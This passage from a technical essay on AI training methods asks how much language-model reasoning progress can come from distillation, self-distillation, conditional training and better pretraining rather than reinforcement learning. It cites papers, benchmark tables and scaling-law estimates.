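Open models trained this way had become much stronger by 2026. One example is the K2 Team's 32-billion-weight model, which had SFT but no RL of its own. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes how NVIDIA fine-tuned a checkpoint of its 550-billion-weight Nemotron Ultra for programming contests, using 477,642 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and no further RL. The checkpoint had already been through RLVR, so this was not progress without RL. NVIDIA fine-tuned the smaller Nemotron Nano on 1.2 million traces and then gave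 it a round of RL with GRPO.

### Gains borrowed from the teacher

The main objection to counting these results as progress outside RL is that the teachers were trained with RL. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes the usual recipe as distilling the traces of large RL-trained models, which takes less compute than running RL on a small model and works better. DeepSeek also alternated RL with fine-tuning to build R1. It used the RL-trained model from one round to write examples, fine-tuned the original checkpoint on them, and began the next round of RL from there.

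If the objection is right, imitation spreads ability from one model to others but doesn't make the best models better. A developer with access to R1 can do without RL, but R1's own developers needed it. The DeepSeek researchers drew much the same conclusion, writing that further advances may still need stronger base models and larger-scale RL. Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation widens a model's range has the same limitation, because their distilled model had learned from R1.

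Du and colleagues tested the objection by looking for training data that did not come from a reasoning model. Volunteers who had competed in mathematics wrote solutions to the same 50 problems, recording their thinking in detail. The team then revised the solutions three times. The second version had labelled phases, including a "But wait..." for obstacles, and the third began with simple special cases. In the fourth, the team tried to present each step in the order a solver would find it. They also had an ordinary instruction-trained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, write thousands of solutions, and used the same model to edit both the human-written and the model-written solutions.

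| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but 20 QwQ solutions in the prompt | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version after editing by the instruct model | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Instruct model's solutions, best set on single attempts | 4,953 | 12.4% | 15.8% |
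| QwQ's solutions | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

Training on the human solutions did no better than putting examples in the prompt. Training on the instruct model's solutions took a hundred times as many examples as training on QwQ's, and produced half the single-attempt gain over the prompted base model. Under majority voting, it produced only 12% of the gain from training on QwQ's solutions.

Du and colleagues suggest that people write up a solution after they have found it, so the text often states a conclusion before the steps that support it. A model that learns to predict such text must state conclusions it has not yet derived. The order of the steps can't be the full explanation, because the fourth version was meant to correct it and scored no better. Style may matter too. QwQ belongs to the same family as the student, and when a Qwen model edited the human solutions, single-attempt accuracy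 doubled. But the edited solutions were also less than half as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

Fifty human solutions are too few to show that human data can't work, and Du and colleagues still expect that carefully written examples could. But the experiment does support the objection, because the examples that worked best came from a reasoning model, and experts tried for several rounds to reproduce whatever made them work and failed.

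A model trained without RL may still benefit from it indirectly, because base models released since late 2024 may have reasoning traces from RL-trained models in their pretraining data. To rule this out, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-trained version, so RL could produce the gain without such traces. No SFT experiment has yet matched that result from a base model equally free of them.

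### How small errors add up

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from mistakes that the teacher doesn't make. Once it makes one, it has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers a training service, calls this compounding error.

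Suppose the student errs with probability ε at each of T steps, as long as it has made no mistake so far. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The first mistake can occur at any of the T steps and make up to T steps wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most εT². If the student has learned to recover in the situations it actually reaches, each mistake leads to only a limited number of wrong steps, and the expected total grows as εT.

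With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and an answer of T = 1,000 steps, a model that can recover from its errors makes about 1 wrong step on average. Without recovery, the upper bound is 1,000, which is every step in the answer. An exact calculation of the worst case gives about 368, because 37% of answers contain no error and the others only go wrong partway through. Doubling the length to 2,000 steps doubles the number of wrong steps with recovery but triples the exact worst case.

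Imitation is less fragile when the student copies a reasoning model, because the model's solutions contain dead ends and corrections that give the student some practice at recovering from mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning alone worked well for DeepSeek. Fragility matters most for long tasks in which an early mistake changes everything that follows, such as an agent's work on a large code base.

### Scoring the student's own text

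In on-policy distillation, the student practises on its own text. Thinking Machines Lab traces the idea partly to DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm in which the teacher labels situations that the student has reached. One step goes as follows:

1. The student writes an answer, sampling at random as in RL.
2. The teacher model processes the answer once and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
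3. Each token gets a reward of log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and those with a negative reward less so.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If the teacher gave it 60%, the reward is +0.18. The average reward over the student's own text is minus the KL divergence between the two models, so it reaches its maximum of zero when they agree.

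No answer key is involved. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because it follows predictably from the earlier tokens. GRPO would give every token in the response the same negative advantage.

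The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) compares how much compute the two methods used. Both started from the same 8-billion-weight checkpoint, which had already been trained to imitate a larger model's text.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 90.0% | 55.6% | – |
| RL | 67.6% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
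| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation achieved 154% of RL's gain on AIME and 135% on GPQA, using a tenth of the compute. It also slightly raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, which RL left unchanged.

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base as the student. The model scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. The company extrapolates that SFT alone would have needed 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and estimates that this would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure applies if the teacher's solutions already exist, and the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them. The teacher was the finished Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had built from the same base model, so the student was recovering what Alibaba's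 post-training had already added.

The compute required can be reduced further. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) describes a variant that generates the student's answers once, scores them once and then trains on the stored results. For one pair of models, 100 steps took 5.0 GPU-hours, compared with 56.8 for standard on-policy distillation. Much of that saving came from shortening the answers from 16,000 tokens to 4,000. Standard distillation with the shorter answers took 11.7 GPU-hours, so storing the answers reduced compute by a factor of 2.3. The paper also reports that training on stored answers often gives better results. If so, the student needs to be trained on text like its own, but not necessarily text from its latest version.

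A score for every token also gives less information than the number of tokens suggests. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that two positions in an answer can differ and still push the weights in nearly the same direction, while other updates reflect quirks of one particular answer. This corrects Ord's comparison of bits, which would give a 10,000-token answer with a score on every token thousands of times as much information as one with a single score. The tenfold saving in Alibaba's experiment is large, but far smaller than that comparison implies.

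Training can also fail. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed partway through training on a set of logic puzzles and never caught up with the teacher. A modified version did better, raising a 1.7-billion-weight student's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to above 41% within 150 updates. GRPO had reached about 25% by then. The 150 updates don't include the 105 steps of GRPO used to produce the teachers in both experiments.

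The objection about borrowed gains therefore applies here too, and current practice at the frontier strengthens it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article, finds that several developers now train a separate RL expert for each field and then distil all the experts into one model. DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra all use this approach, the last with more than ten teachers. The experts are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, so what they can teach it comes mostly from RL. On-policy distillation lets these developers avoid running RL on every skill in a single model, where later training tends to erode earlier gains, but they still need RL to train the experts.

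Whether on-policy distillation counts as RL is debatable. It does use scores of the student's own attempts to change the student's weights, and Thinking Machines Lab implemented it with a one-line change to RL code. But it fails Byrnes's condition that nobody knows what the ideal output would have been, because the teacher supplies a full set of probabilities at every position. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* shows that the resemblance to RL comes from the direction of the KL divergence. The direction used above gives an RL-style update with a reward for each token, while the opposite direction gives ordinary supervised training towards the teacher's probabilities. Both directions can be used with text that the student wrote. On-policy distillation is a borderline case, like filtered fine-tuning, and its results are best counted separately.

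### Models that teach themselves

Self-distillation can avoid borrowing gains from another model by using the same model, with some temporary advantage, as the teacher. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses this method for its model Composer 2.5. According to Hugging Face, Cursor adds a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt, and the model with the hint is used to train the model without it until the model behaves as if it had the hint.

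For mathematics, the obvious hint is a worked solution. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried this on five models that had already learned to reason at length, and accuracy on three competition sets fell by as much as 17% in relative terms. A likely reason is that a model with the solution in view doesn't need to explore or check, so it teaches a shortcut that the student can't follow without the solution.

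By contrast, *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 66.0% in 100 steps of a modified form of self-distillation. Its answers grew from about 3,900 tokens to 17,600. Qwen3 models can answer with or without extended thinking, and the short answers at the start suggest that it was switched off. If it was, the training may mainly have switched on reasoning that Alibaba had already trained into the model. That would also fit the result from Kaur and colleagues, whose models were already reasoning at length and had less to gain. When the researchers used only one of the method's two components, accuracy never rose above 2.4%.

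In the cleanest example, Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, trained a base model to imitate its own power-sampled answers, using no reference solutions. They ran Karan and Du's sampler on 500 training problems and fine-tuned the model on the stored answers. The slow sampling happens only once, before training, and the finished model writes answers at normal speed.

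| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| After self-distillation | 64.3% | 72.2% | – |

At low temperature, the trained model matched power sampling with a small fraction of the compute per answer. Tomihari and Sato did not include an RL model in this comparison, but Karan and Du's GRPO model, trained from the same base, scored 78.5%. Measured against that score, self-distillation recovered about 77% of RL's gain. Sampling from the untrained model at low temperature already recovered 63% of that gain, so training accounts for much less than the full rise from 50.8% to 72.2%.

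Tomihari and Sato also derive when sharpening a model helps. For a given question, the rate at which accuracy changes with the power α is

d(accuracy)/dα = covariance(correctness, log-probability of the answer)

where the covariance is taken over answers drawn at that α. In the earlier example, where six correct derivations share 60% of the probability and one wrong response has 40%, each derivation is less likely than the wrong response. The covariance is therefore negative, about −0.33 at α = 1, and accuracy falls as α rises. A randomly initialised network served as an extreme case. Power sampling made its text more likely but never correct.

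The student learned only from its own base model, which makes this one of the few gains from imitation that needed no RL-trained teacher. The result has the same limits as power sampling. The tests covered models with at most about 7 billion weights, the main results are on a moderately difficult benchmark, and the base model's pretraining data may have contained similar problems. When Talwar and colleagues imitated the power distribution more closely, the answers became too short to be useful, so the success here may depend on the sampler not fully matching that distribution.

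### Asking for a good answer

Conditional training needs no separate teacher model. Developers label each piece of data with its quality, train the model to predict the data given the label, and supply the best label when they use the model. Bad examples are useful too, because the model learns to associate them with a different label.

The modern version began with *Decision Transformer* (2021), in which Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a model on recordings of video games and simulated robots. Before each move, the training sequence gave the total reward still to come. At test time, the researchers started the sequence with a high total, and the model continued with moves that usually go with one that high. Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied a similar idea to text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They tagged sentences in the pretraining data as good or bad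 according to an automatic score, then had the model generate text after the good tag. They wanted to make the output less objectionable rather than make the model more capable.

In theory, the method could be very powerful. By Bayes' rule,

p(answer | "correct") = p(answer) × p("correct" | answer) / p("correct")

A base model that is right 20% of the time would always be right if it followed this formula exactly. But to follow it, the model would have to know as it writes which steps lead to a correct answer, which amounts to solving the problem. A real model can only learn signs of quality it can recognise, such as careful working. A faulty derivation that ends in 735 by luck also gets the same "correct" label as a sound one. And if the prompt requests a better score than any in the data, the model has to extrapolate, which it may not do.

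No frontier developer appears to have published a reasoning model that relies mainly on conditional training. The closest large-scale method is Cursor's use of hints, in which Cursor also prompts the model for better behaviour and then trains that behaviour in. Conditional training remains largely untested as a way to make language models more capable.

### Where imitation and reinforcement learning meet

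The formula for conditioning on success also appears in RL. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a difference in how RL and supervised learning weight problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, RL maximizes p, while maximum likelihood, the objective behind pretraining and SFT, maximizes log p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so maximum likelihood gives a weight of 100 to a problem the model solves 1% of the time and a weight of 2 to one it solves half the time. The basic RL objective gives both problems a weight of 1.

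The two objectives are the ends of a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + ...]

The k-th term contains (1 − p)^k, the chance that k attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives ordinary RL, and keeping them all gives maximum likelihood. With 16 terms, the weight on the problem with a 1% success rate is about 15. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, for any number of terms, the gradient is right on average if the algorithm makes that many attempts at a problem and averages the updates from only the successful ones.

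MaxRL changes one line of GRPO, dividing by the group's mean score instead of the standard deviation. When two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +3, compared with +1.73 under GRPO. When only one is correct, it gets +7, compared with +2.65.

Tajwar and colleagues first tried MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is available for comparison. With 1,024 attempts per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training, while a standard RL algorithm with the same number of attempts made little progress. On reasoning tasks with a perfect checker, they report that models trained with MaxRL used extra attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as those trained with GRPO.

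MaxRL counts as RL here because scores of the model's own attempts change its weights. But without an extra term that reduces noise, its update is SFT on the model's own correct answers, with each solved problem counting equally. The lack of this equal counting may help explain Chaudhry's weak result for filtered fine-tuning, where easier problems supplied most of the training examples. Counting each solved problem equally would have reduced that imbalance and might have removed some of GRPO's advantage.

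Random search over weights is hard to classify for a different reason. The developer adds small random changes to a model's weights, scores each altered copy on a set of problems, and keeps the best copy or moves the weights towards the better ones. The method doesn't assign credit or blame to individual tokens, and it doesn't need gradients. But it still uses scores of the model's attempts to choose the weights, and it meets all of Byrnes's conditions, so it falls on the RL side of the boundary. The 13-number result from Morris and colleagues makes such a search more plausible, because it shows that a useful change can lie in a very small space. Comparing the copies would still take a lot of compute. To distinguish 78% accuracy from 76% at two standard errors, a developer would need to test each copy on about 3,600 separate problems.

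Distribution matching is also hard to classify as reinforcement learning or an alternative to it. It trains a model to match a target distribution that gives better answers more probability, rather than to maximise its score. In principle this keeps a wider variety of good answers, which might suit moral questions, where several answers can be defensible. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with detailed scoring rubrics. It compared FlowRL, a distribution-matching method, with four reward-maximising algorithms, including GRPO and its later refinement, DAPO.

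| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B | Ethical theories, Qwen2.5-7B | Ethical theories, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

FlowRL beat GRPO but lost to DAPO in every column, with 65 to 92% of DAPO's gain. The choice of algorithm within the reward-maximising group mattered more than the difference between the two groups. The researchers also mapped high-scoring answers by meaning and found them more alike on moral dilemmas than on mathematics problems, so a method that preserves variety would have little variety to preserve. However, they show only six cases, and the rubrics may have favoured one style of answer. The training scores came from a small judge model that agreed with GPT-5's rubric decisions 87% of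 the time on the dilemmas and 69% on the ethical theories, so some of the gains could reflect the judge's preferences. FlowRL and DAPO both learn from rewards on the model's own attempts, which means the experiment compares two kinds of RL. A third group of models, trained by SFT on well-argued answers, would be needed to show how much of the gain required RL.

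## How much improvement is left in pretraining?

Sampling and self-distillation can only draw on what a base model is already likely to produce, and imitation mostly passes on what another model learned through RL. Better pretraining would improve the base model itself. A developer can improve pretraining by using more compute, collecting more or better text, getting the model to learn more from each token, or changing the architecture or the optimiser (the procedure that turns prediction errors into weight changes).

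### What a lower loss is worth

Pretraining tries to lower the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.43 means a typical probability of e^−3.43, or 3.2%. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that loss falls predictably as models and training sets grow. Their "Chinchilla" law, the starting point for *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is

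L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to training runs.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fitted a simpler law for models that all learned from the same 200 million tokens:

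loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. It gives a loss of 3.78 for a model with 150 million weights, 3.60 for 300 million, 3.51 for 600 million and 3.47 for 1.2 billion. Each doubling removes half of the remaining distance to 3.43, and no model gets below 3.43 without more text or a better method. Size usually helps more slowly than this. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, halving the part of the loss that depends on size takes 7.7 times as many weights.

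A steady fall in loss can still give uneven progress on useful tasks. Loss averages over every token of ordinary text, and few of those tokens bear on whether a program runs. Test scores also follow an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(s × (c − d))

where σ is the logistic function, c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how sharply scores rise. With s = 3, four equal steps in capability of half a unit each would take a score from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. Someone following that benchmark alone would see slow progress, then a leap, then a plateau, although capability rose by the same amount each time.

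### GPT-4.5 and the case that pretraining had stalled

The releases of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 in early 2025 made many people doubt that larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile. The writer Andriy Burkov, quoted that April by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), concluded that making a model bigger "no longer provides benefits" unless RL has taught it to reason. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, the model cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input tokens and 10 times as much for output tokens. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst at Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and had seen this as a disaster.

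A model can perform as well as the scaling law predicted and still disappoint its developer. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, to estimate how benchmark scores vary with compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored on or above the extrapolated trend.

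The results are similar on the capability scale from Ho and colleagues, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. From three generations of Llama models, they estimate that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. GPT-4.5 gained 0.49, slightly more than the extra compute alone should have added. But it came almost two years after GPT-4, and better data and methods should also have added something in that time. This suggests that scaling still worked, but that OpenAI's other work on pretraining added little. Reasoning training achieved more with a smaller model, o1, which scores 2.28 at its high setting.

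GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

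If the illustration is roughly right, OpenAI had reason to cut back pretraining even if it was still working, because reasoning training was a better use of resources. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because experiments on larger models take longer and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Llama 4 is better evidence that pretraining has stalled. Its largest version, Behemoth, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute and still did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. But one developer's poor result could be due to its data or methods, so it is weak evidence about pretraining in general.

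Epoch AI expected the shift away from pretraining to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, so it would soon take up much of the training budget and could then grow only as fast as that budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra a year later doesn't establish whether Epoch AI was right, because it is a developer's statement about its own product and doesn't specify how much pretraining contributed. Testing the forecast would require a reliable figure for Astra's training compute.

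### How quickly training is becoming more efficient

Better data and methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from data.

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate in three steps:

1. Within each Llama generation, where Meta kept the recipe fixed, they measured how much capability rose with compute. The average was 0.168 units for each unit of ln(compute).
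2. They subtracted this effect from the capabilities of frontier models. What remained rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. They converted the rise back into compute: e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

The answer depends heavily on the first step, which is based on only twelve models. Using only Llama 2 gives a fourfold fall, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall.

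*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, reports a higher figure using a simpler method. For each level on a combined benchmark index, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average across levels, with weights set by the writer's judgement, gives a 60-fold fall. The writer expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

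"Catch-up" progress means reaching a level that some model has already reached. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, which saves them a lot of compute but cannot help the leader advance. One commenter on the post's full version considers the estimate too high even for catch-up. Later models may have been trained harder for the benchmarks, and many use far more compute per answer.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Pretraining separate from RL? |
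|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Scaling law fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Yes, it covers pretraining only |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× (1× to 50×) | No |
| MIRI | Models that reached each level with least compute, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | No, it includes all post-training |

Only the lowest estimate isolates pretraining, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews these and other estimates, none of them fully captures post-training either, because developers publish too little about how much compute it uses. The article's own guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The 60-fold figure includes gains from RL, distillation and reasoning training, so it doesn't measure progress in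 pretraining alone.

RL probably explains part of the difference. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to frontier capability over time, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, the best-fitting break between the lines is in April 2024, some months before the first of those models. The method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the date deserves little weight.

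We can use these numbers to make a rough guess at what pretraining could do alone. Suppose its methods improve threefold a year, as in the 2024 estimate, and its compute grows fourfold, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite. Each year would then be equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute, which would add 0.168 × ln 12 ≈ 0.42 units (0.30 to 0.50 with the slopes from the separate Llama generations). That is about the pace of progress before April 2024 and roughly 60% of the pace since. The calculation assumes that developers will keep paying for the compute, but Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute.

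The estimate also assumes that past gains did not depend on growing scale. Epoch AI's review describes experiments comparing the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss in a small run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. At the size of a frontier run, the transformer and later improvements together would give a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although this figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Most of that gain came from two changes: the transformer itself and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. If this pattern is general, efficiency has improved quickly largely because compute grew, and the gains would slow if compute growth slowed. Better data could still help without extra compute, and Epoch AI's writer thinks data explain much of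 the recent progress.

### Learning more from the same text

Kim and colleagues report that web text grows by about 3% a year, far more slowly than the compute available for pretraining. Developers who run short of text can repeat it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades quickly.

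Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from a fixed body of text with unlimited compute. With a standard recipe and 200 million tokens, adding more passes over the text or more weights eventually made the model worse, because it memorised its training text. They then raised weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models from different random starts and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

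| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Stronger weight decay, size extrapolated without limit | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-weight models, number extrapolated without limit | 3.27 |
| Ensemble, size and number both extrapolated without limit | 3.17 |

They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. An ensemble needs more compute for every answer, but a single 300-million-weight model trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. On three simple benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, the best ensemble scored about 9 points higher than the best standard model.

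The best recipe's fivefold saving in data removes only about a third of the avoidable loss. The fitted laws put the loss that would remain with unlimited text at about 1.9. The standard recipe's loss is 1.85 above that level, and the best recipe's is 1.27 above it.

The same methods worked on a model of more practical size. Kim and colleagues continued the training of Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical web text and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. Its average score rose from 24.3% to 39.2% after 73 billion tokens with an earlier study's settings. An ensemble of eight models reached 40.6% with only 4 billion tokens of the same text. A single model trained on those 4 billion tokens with smaller batches and several passes reached 35.8%, so better settings and repetition were enough to get about three quarters of the gain from the full text. This is closer than most results outside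 RL to a gain that needs few extra resources. However, the 73-billion-token run was not tuned in the same way and would presumably have scored higher with better settings.

Several groups have since extended the approach. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained on only 100 million tokens and lowered the loss by more than 0.15 compared with earlier recipes. They chose their settings from small runs and confirmed them with up to 12 times as much compute. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found that averaging models delays overfitting and can beat a single wider or deeper model with the same training budget. Many frontier-sized runs would be expensive, so *q0* (2026) builds its ensemble from snapshots of a single run. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*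 (2026) instead hides part of the input at random during training, which also reduces overfitting. It finds that Chinchilla's law fits badly when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, so developers can't just use that law to predict how large such gains will be.

Whether these gains hold at frontier scale is unknown. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, while the K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion, more than 9,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues' fits predict that the saving will stay constant as the amount of text grows, but each fit uses only four data points. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

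### Rewritten text and early reasoning data

Developers can also make new text from old. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the scaling law to repeated and paraphrased text, so that developers can tell whether compute, data or model size is the main limit on a run. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-weight model, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The new model matched the loss of 3.43 that the earlier law had predicted for a single model of unlimited size. This gain did not come from a stronger teacher model.

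Most synthetic data come from stronger models, which makes their benefit harder to count as progress in pretraining. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A teacher trained with RL also passes on some of the gain from RL.

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning data early in training by pretraining four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The baseline was trained on general web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, question-and-answer data with worked reasoning made up 20% of the mixture. After pretraining, the baseline averaged 52.7% on standard tests, and the best of the other three averaged 64.1%.

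The team then applied the same SFT and GRPO to the baseline and to a model pretrained on the most varied reasoning data. On a harder set of tests, the baseline scored 37.9% and the other model scored 56.7%. On AIME 2024, they scored 12.3% and 45.2%, respectively.

Even with twice as much SFT data, the baseline reached only 34.0%, below the 37.3% of the weakest model that had seen reasoning data in pretraining. Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot make up for a weak start, but doubling the SFT data is a limited test of this. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, probably far more than the doubled SFT set. The experiment shows that a large amount of reasoning data helps, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing the data early. Some of the data also consisted of long solutions from strong teacher models.

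Almost all of the lead that Akter and colleagues report was there before RL began. On the same tests, it fell from 22 points after SFT to 19 after RL in mathematics and from 25 to 19 in programming, and it stayed at about 18 in science. Akter and colleagues say the lead kept growing through RL, but these scores suggest it did not.

### What pretraining gives reinforcement learning to work with

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether RL can teach a model something that pretraining left out. To control all of the training data, they pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

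RL failed to teach models to solve problems in a particular setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, in the form of the simplest two-step problems, RL succeeded on problems with up to 20 steps. Models pretrained on problems of 2 to 10 steps also learned to solve longer ones if RL used problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could occasionally solve. RL on problems of 2 to 10 steps raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged. On this evidence, RL can combine skills in new ways, but only if the pretraining data includes at least a small amount of each one. The models are tiny and the problems artificial, so the 1% threshold probably means little for real models.

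Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied real models at a larger scale. They midtrained seven base models, with 3 to 24 billion weights, on about 27 billion tokens each, and then applied RL to most of them. For the three that they followed most closely, the averages over mathematics, programming and science were:

| Model | Base | After midtraining | After midtraining and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
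| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11.2% | 29.5% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2% | 25.1% | 35.1% |

Midtraining supplied about 60% of the total gain in each case, using very little text compared with pretraining. This may overstate how much models can improve without RL, because the midtraining data included solutions from reasoning models and these base models could solve almost no AIME problems beforehand. Frontier developers generally midtrain their models already, so they have probably gotten much of this gain.

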